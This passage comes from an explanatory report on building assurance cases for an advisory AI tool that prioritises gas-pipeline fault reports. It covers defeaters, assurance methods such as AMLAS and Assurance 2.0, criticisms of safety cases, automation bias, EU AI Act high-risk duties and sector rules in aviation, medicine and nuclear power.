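Averages can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose 30 of the 100 urgent reports are of gas leaks. The crew might overlook 2 leaks and 18 other faults when working alone, but 6 leaks and 4 other faults when using the tool. The tool would halve the total overlooked, but people living near the pipes would be three times as likely to have their leak overlooked. The top claim should therefore hold separately for each type of fault that can kill.

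The list of subclaims may also be incomplete. In the hazard analysis, the crew lost track of a leak because one operator opened the report and then answered the phone. None of the four subclaims covers that. Reviewers can catch such gaps by checking which subclaim covers each hazard.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when an audit finds that the tool misses half of all gas leaks. Others weaken the evidence. For example, the operators in the experiment may all have come from the day shift, while the worst delays happen at night. A defeater can also show that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound and the claim is true. The tool may have caught 90% of last year's urgent reports, but that is weak evidence of how it will perform next year if the company is about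 to connect a new pipeline.

For each defeater, the writers can produce evidence against it, change the operation or narrow the claim. For example, if an experiment included only day-shift operators, the writers can repeat it at night or restrict the tool to day shifts. If none of these responses is possible, they record the defeater as a remaining doubt, and the person who approves the tool has to accept it knowingly.

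Suppose the company wants to approve the tool with the smaller crew. The queue model already shows that the routing subclaim is false, so the honest choices are to hire more people, openly accept longer waits, or leave the reports in order of arrival. Rewording the subclaim to cover only flagged reports would make it true again, but the hazard would remain.

### Four methods and what they say about operators

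AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, deals with a model built for one purpose. Its users start from the safety requirements that the wider system places on the model, then build the argument through the data, training, testing and deployment. For the fault-report tool, its main value would be making the developers justify their data, including labels from the night crews, who habitually mark seal leaks as routine. Operators' behaviour enters the argument only through the safety requirements. If those don't cover how often people accept a wrong label, a model can meet all of them and still mislead the crew.

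York's BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) places AMLAS inside a larger case with separate parts for the whole system in which the model works, ethical trade-offs, and general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The ethical part would expose the gas-leak problem, since it requires a justification that affected people or their representatives could accept. Habli and colleagues also recognise that human oversight can fail when staff do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI. But their outline lists oversight as one control alongside redundancy and monitoring, and the people writing the case still have to work out how to test it.

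In their approach, Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be "indefeasible". This means that reviewers have searched so thoroughly for defeaters that they do not expect any credible new information to change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the scrutiny to reflect how much depends on the decision as well as on the system. For example, an advisory AI tool might use the same software to reorder the queue and to close routine reports, but letting it close reports needs far stronger evidence.

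Bloomfield and Rushby warn that users adapt to a tool and find unplanned uses for it. They note that existing human factors guidance mostly concerns trained operators. Assurance 2.0 provides rules for reasoning about evidence on operators but not the evidence itself, so a perfectly logical case could rest on an experiment that was too easy.

Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, offer reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence. The templates cover comparison with an existing system, decisions based on thresholds, discovery of a model's abilities by testing, and repeated updates. The comparison template fits the top claim here. The update template addresses changes that an outside supplier can make to a language model after the owner has finished assessing it, a problem that rarely arose in older safety cases.

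The worked case study is an AI system for evaluating government tenders, a task that doesn't require users to respond within minutes to an emergency such as a gas leak. The templates sort evidence into seven families, including expert judgment, formal proof and data from operation, but none is specific to how users respond. An operator experiment and a test of the model alone would both fit under empirical evidence, so the experiment is easy to leave out.

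The control room's assurance case could sensibly combine AMLAS for the classifier, a system-level argument like York's for the operation, and an Assurance 2.0 search for defeaters in both. The subclaim about operator response would still need the most original work.

### Criticisms and replies

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a developer of the STPA hazard analysis method, has long made this criticism of safety cases and prefers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is an example. One of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

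The usual response is to search deliberately for defeaters. This works best when the searcher is not the author and has enough time, access to the data, and the authority to delay the launch. For example, an engineer from another site could write the strongest possible case against the control room's tool. That engineer might ask why the test left out reports with missing labels, or sit with the night shift and discover that nobody reads the bottom of the queue. A reviewer who receives only the finished document is less likely to find either problem. A reviewer is also less independent when the company chooses and pays them.

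Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. For example, a company can hire a consultant to write 300 pages that no operator ever sees. One test is whether anything in the control room would change if a claim failed. For the fault-report tool, the case could state that the supervisor goes back to handling reports in order of arrival if an audit finds three missed urgent reports, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements so that the case changes with the system, but someone still has to act when a measurement crosses its limit.

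Numbers can make a case look more certain than it is. If the writers are 95% confident in each of the four subclaims, multiplying gives 0.95⁴, or about 81% confidence that all four are true. This assumes that the subclaims fail independently. Here they could easily fail together, because the test score, the choice of planted errors in the experiment and the audit results all depend on the same labels. If the four subclaims always failed together, the confidence would be 95%, and if no two ever failed together, it would be 80%.

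The inputs are a bigger problem than the multiplication. The 95% for classification comes from counting reports, whereas the 95% for operator response may be someone's impression of a small experiment. Neither number includes the chance that a hazard is missing from the case. It is more useful to test the decision against the worst plausible value of each measurement. At a sensitivity of 82%, the tool still outperforms a crew that recognises 80% of urgent reports without it, but not one that recognises 90%.

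The hardest criticism to answer is that there is little proof that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, concede that organisations adopt it because it seems sensible rather than on conclusive evidence. Good evidence would be hard to get because industries often introduced safety cases after a disaster, when they were probably changing much else as well, and because major accidents are too rare for a quick comparison.

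Supporters of assurance cases can fairly reply that an organisation has to combine its evidence somehow, and that an explicit argument is easier to challenge than a manager's unstated judgment. That is a good reason to write an assurance case, but it does not show that doing so prevents accidents. It would be easier to test whether assurance cases help reviewers find flaws. Researchers could hide flaws in a set of test reports and give the reports to two groups of reviewers, one with an assurance case and one without. If the first group found no more flaws than the second, supporters would have to explain what the extra work achieves.

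### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as critical infrastructure and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

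The Act does not require an assurance case by name, but several of its duties would produce evidence for one.

| Part of the case | What the Act requires for high-risk AI | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Appropriate accuracy, with its level and metrics declared in the instructions | The minimum sensitivity |
| Routing | Resilience to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people | How long a report may wait |
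| Operator response | A design that people can oversee, override and stop | How often operators actually catch errors |
| Continued validity | A plan for monitoring after the system is on the market | How large a decline the plan must be able to detect |

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the accuracy duty, and an online copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the full wording on resilience. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

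The AI Act's oversight duty is the one most relevant to operators. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to provide the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the causes of this bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between the supplier and the organisation using the system. In the control room, the supplier designs the screen and the company decides how many operators work at night, and both decisions affect whether anyone questions a label.

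Operators' awareness of automation bias is also weak evidence that they will catch an AI system's errors. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and planted errors still misled them. A supplier could put a warning about automation bias in the manual without anyone measuring whether it helps.

### Whether the fault-report tool is high-risk

These duties apply only if the tool counts as high-risk, and some of the European Commission's draft examples suggest that it does while others suggest that it doesn't. The Commission's *Essential Services* lists software that identifies life-threatening calls waiting in an emergency queue as high-risk, even though a human call-taker decides which call to prioritise. The fault-report tool does much the same with written reports.

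The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* puts a tool that warns an electricity control centre of likely outages outside the high-risk group, because the tool is one precaution among several and a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning does not cover missed warnings, which can be dangerous if operators stop checking for themselves because the tool usually warns them. The same page treats as high-risk a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown. A supplier could plausibly compare the fault-report tool to either system.

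The 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a "safety component", which decides the matter for infrastructure. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The supplier determines the intended purpose, and software meant solely for convenience or efficiency has no safety function. The fault-report tool could still qualify even if its supplier called it an efficiency aid, because its failure could endanger people.

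Having an operator in charge does not exempt a tool from high-risk status either. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that follows from that status. The guidelines were published in May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can also take on the supplier's duties, without developing anything, if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, if sorting fault reports is high-risk, a company whose staff use an office chat assistant to sort them could become responsible for the technical documentation and safety assessment that a supplier of a sorting system must provide.

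If a private company installs the fault-report tool before the duties begin, the duties apply to that tool only once its design changes significantly. Suppliers can also keep selling the same model unchanged. This spares companies from reassessing every old system, but it gives suppliers a reason to delay major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

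Suppliers will eventually be able to rely on harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption that a system meets the matching duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one as published and the rest as still in development. The published standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the supplier's quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Following it would help show that the supplier has sound testing procedures, but not that the tool catches enough gas leaks.

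### Aviation, medicine and nuclear power

European aviation has its own safety law, so most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The July 2026 amendment extended this obligation to more parts of the aviation law. The Act's effect on aviation therefore depends largely on those rules. In 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance that included human factors objectives for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In November 2025, it proposed more formal specifications.

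In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US FAA favours introducing AI gradually and building on existing safety methods. The roadmap is not binding. For a change to air traffic control such as SMART, the FAA's safety management procedure is the more relevant source of evidence.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that makes recommendations to clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The reasoning behind it resembles the argument that advice is safe because a person decides. CORA's users could check its sources but still gave up about a third of the correct answers it contradicted, so being able to check advice is poor evidence that people will check it successfully.

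For software that the FDA does regulate, an approved change plan can provide evidence of continued validity, but evidence about patient outcomes remains rare.

England's health service comes close to requiring an assurance case. Its clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, have long required a safety case from the maker of health software and another from the organisation that installs it. This division suits advisory AI, because the maker knows how the model works and the hospital knows who responds to its alerts. But the assumptions in the two cases must be consistent. If the maker assumes that a nurse reads every unflagged record and the hospital assumes that the software catches everything serious, each case can look sound on its own even though nobody is checking for what the software misses.

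British nuclear operators already need safety cases to run their sites. The 2021 report for ONR found that the regulator's safety principles were strong enough for AI, but that the supporting guidance needed interpretation. For computer-based safety systems, ONR expects evidence of high-quality development and, separately, independent checks of the finished product. Evidence of high-quality development is harder to provide for machine learning because, as Adelard found, AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour.

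The assurance case for a tool that only advises could rely more on independent checks. A second team might label its own sample of fault reports and test both the software and the crew on that sample. The NRC has acknowledged a shortage of nuclear experiments, so a nuclear operator would probably have to run its own simulator trials to support the operator-response subclaim.
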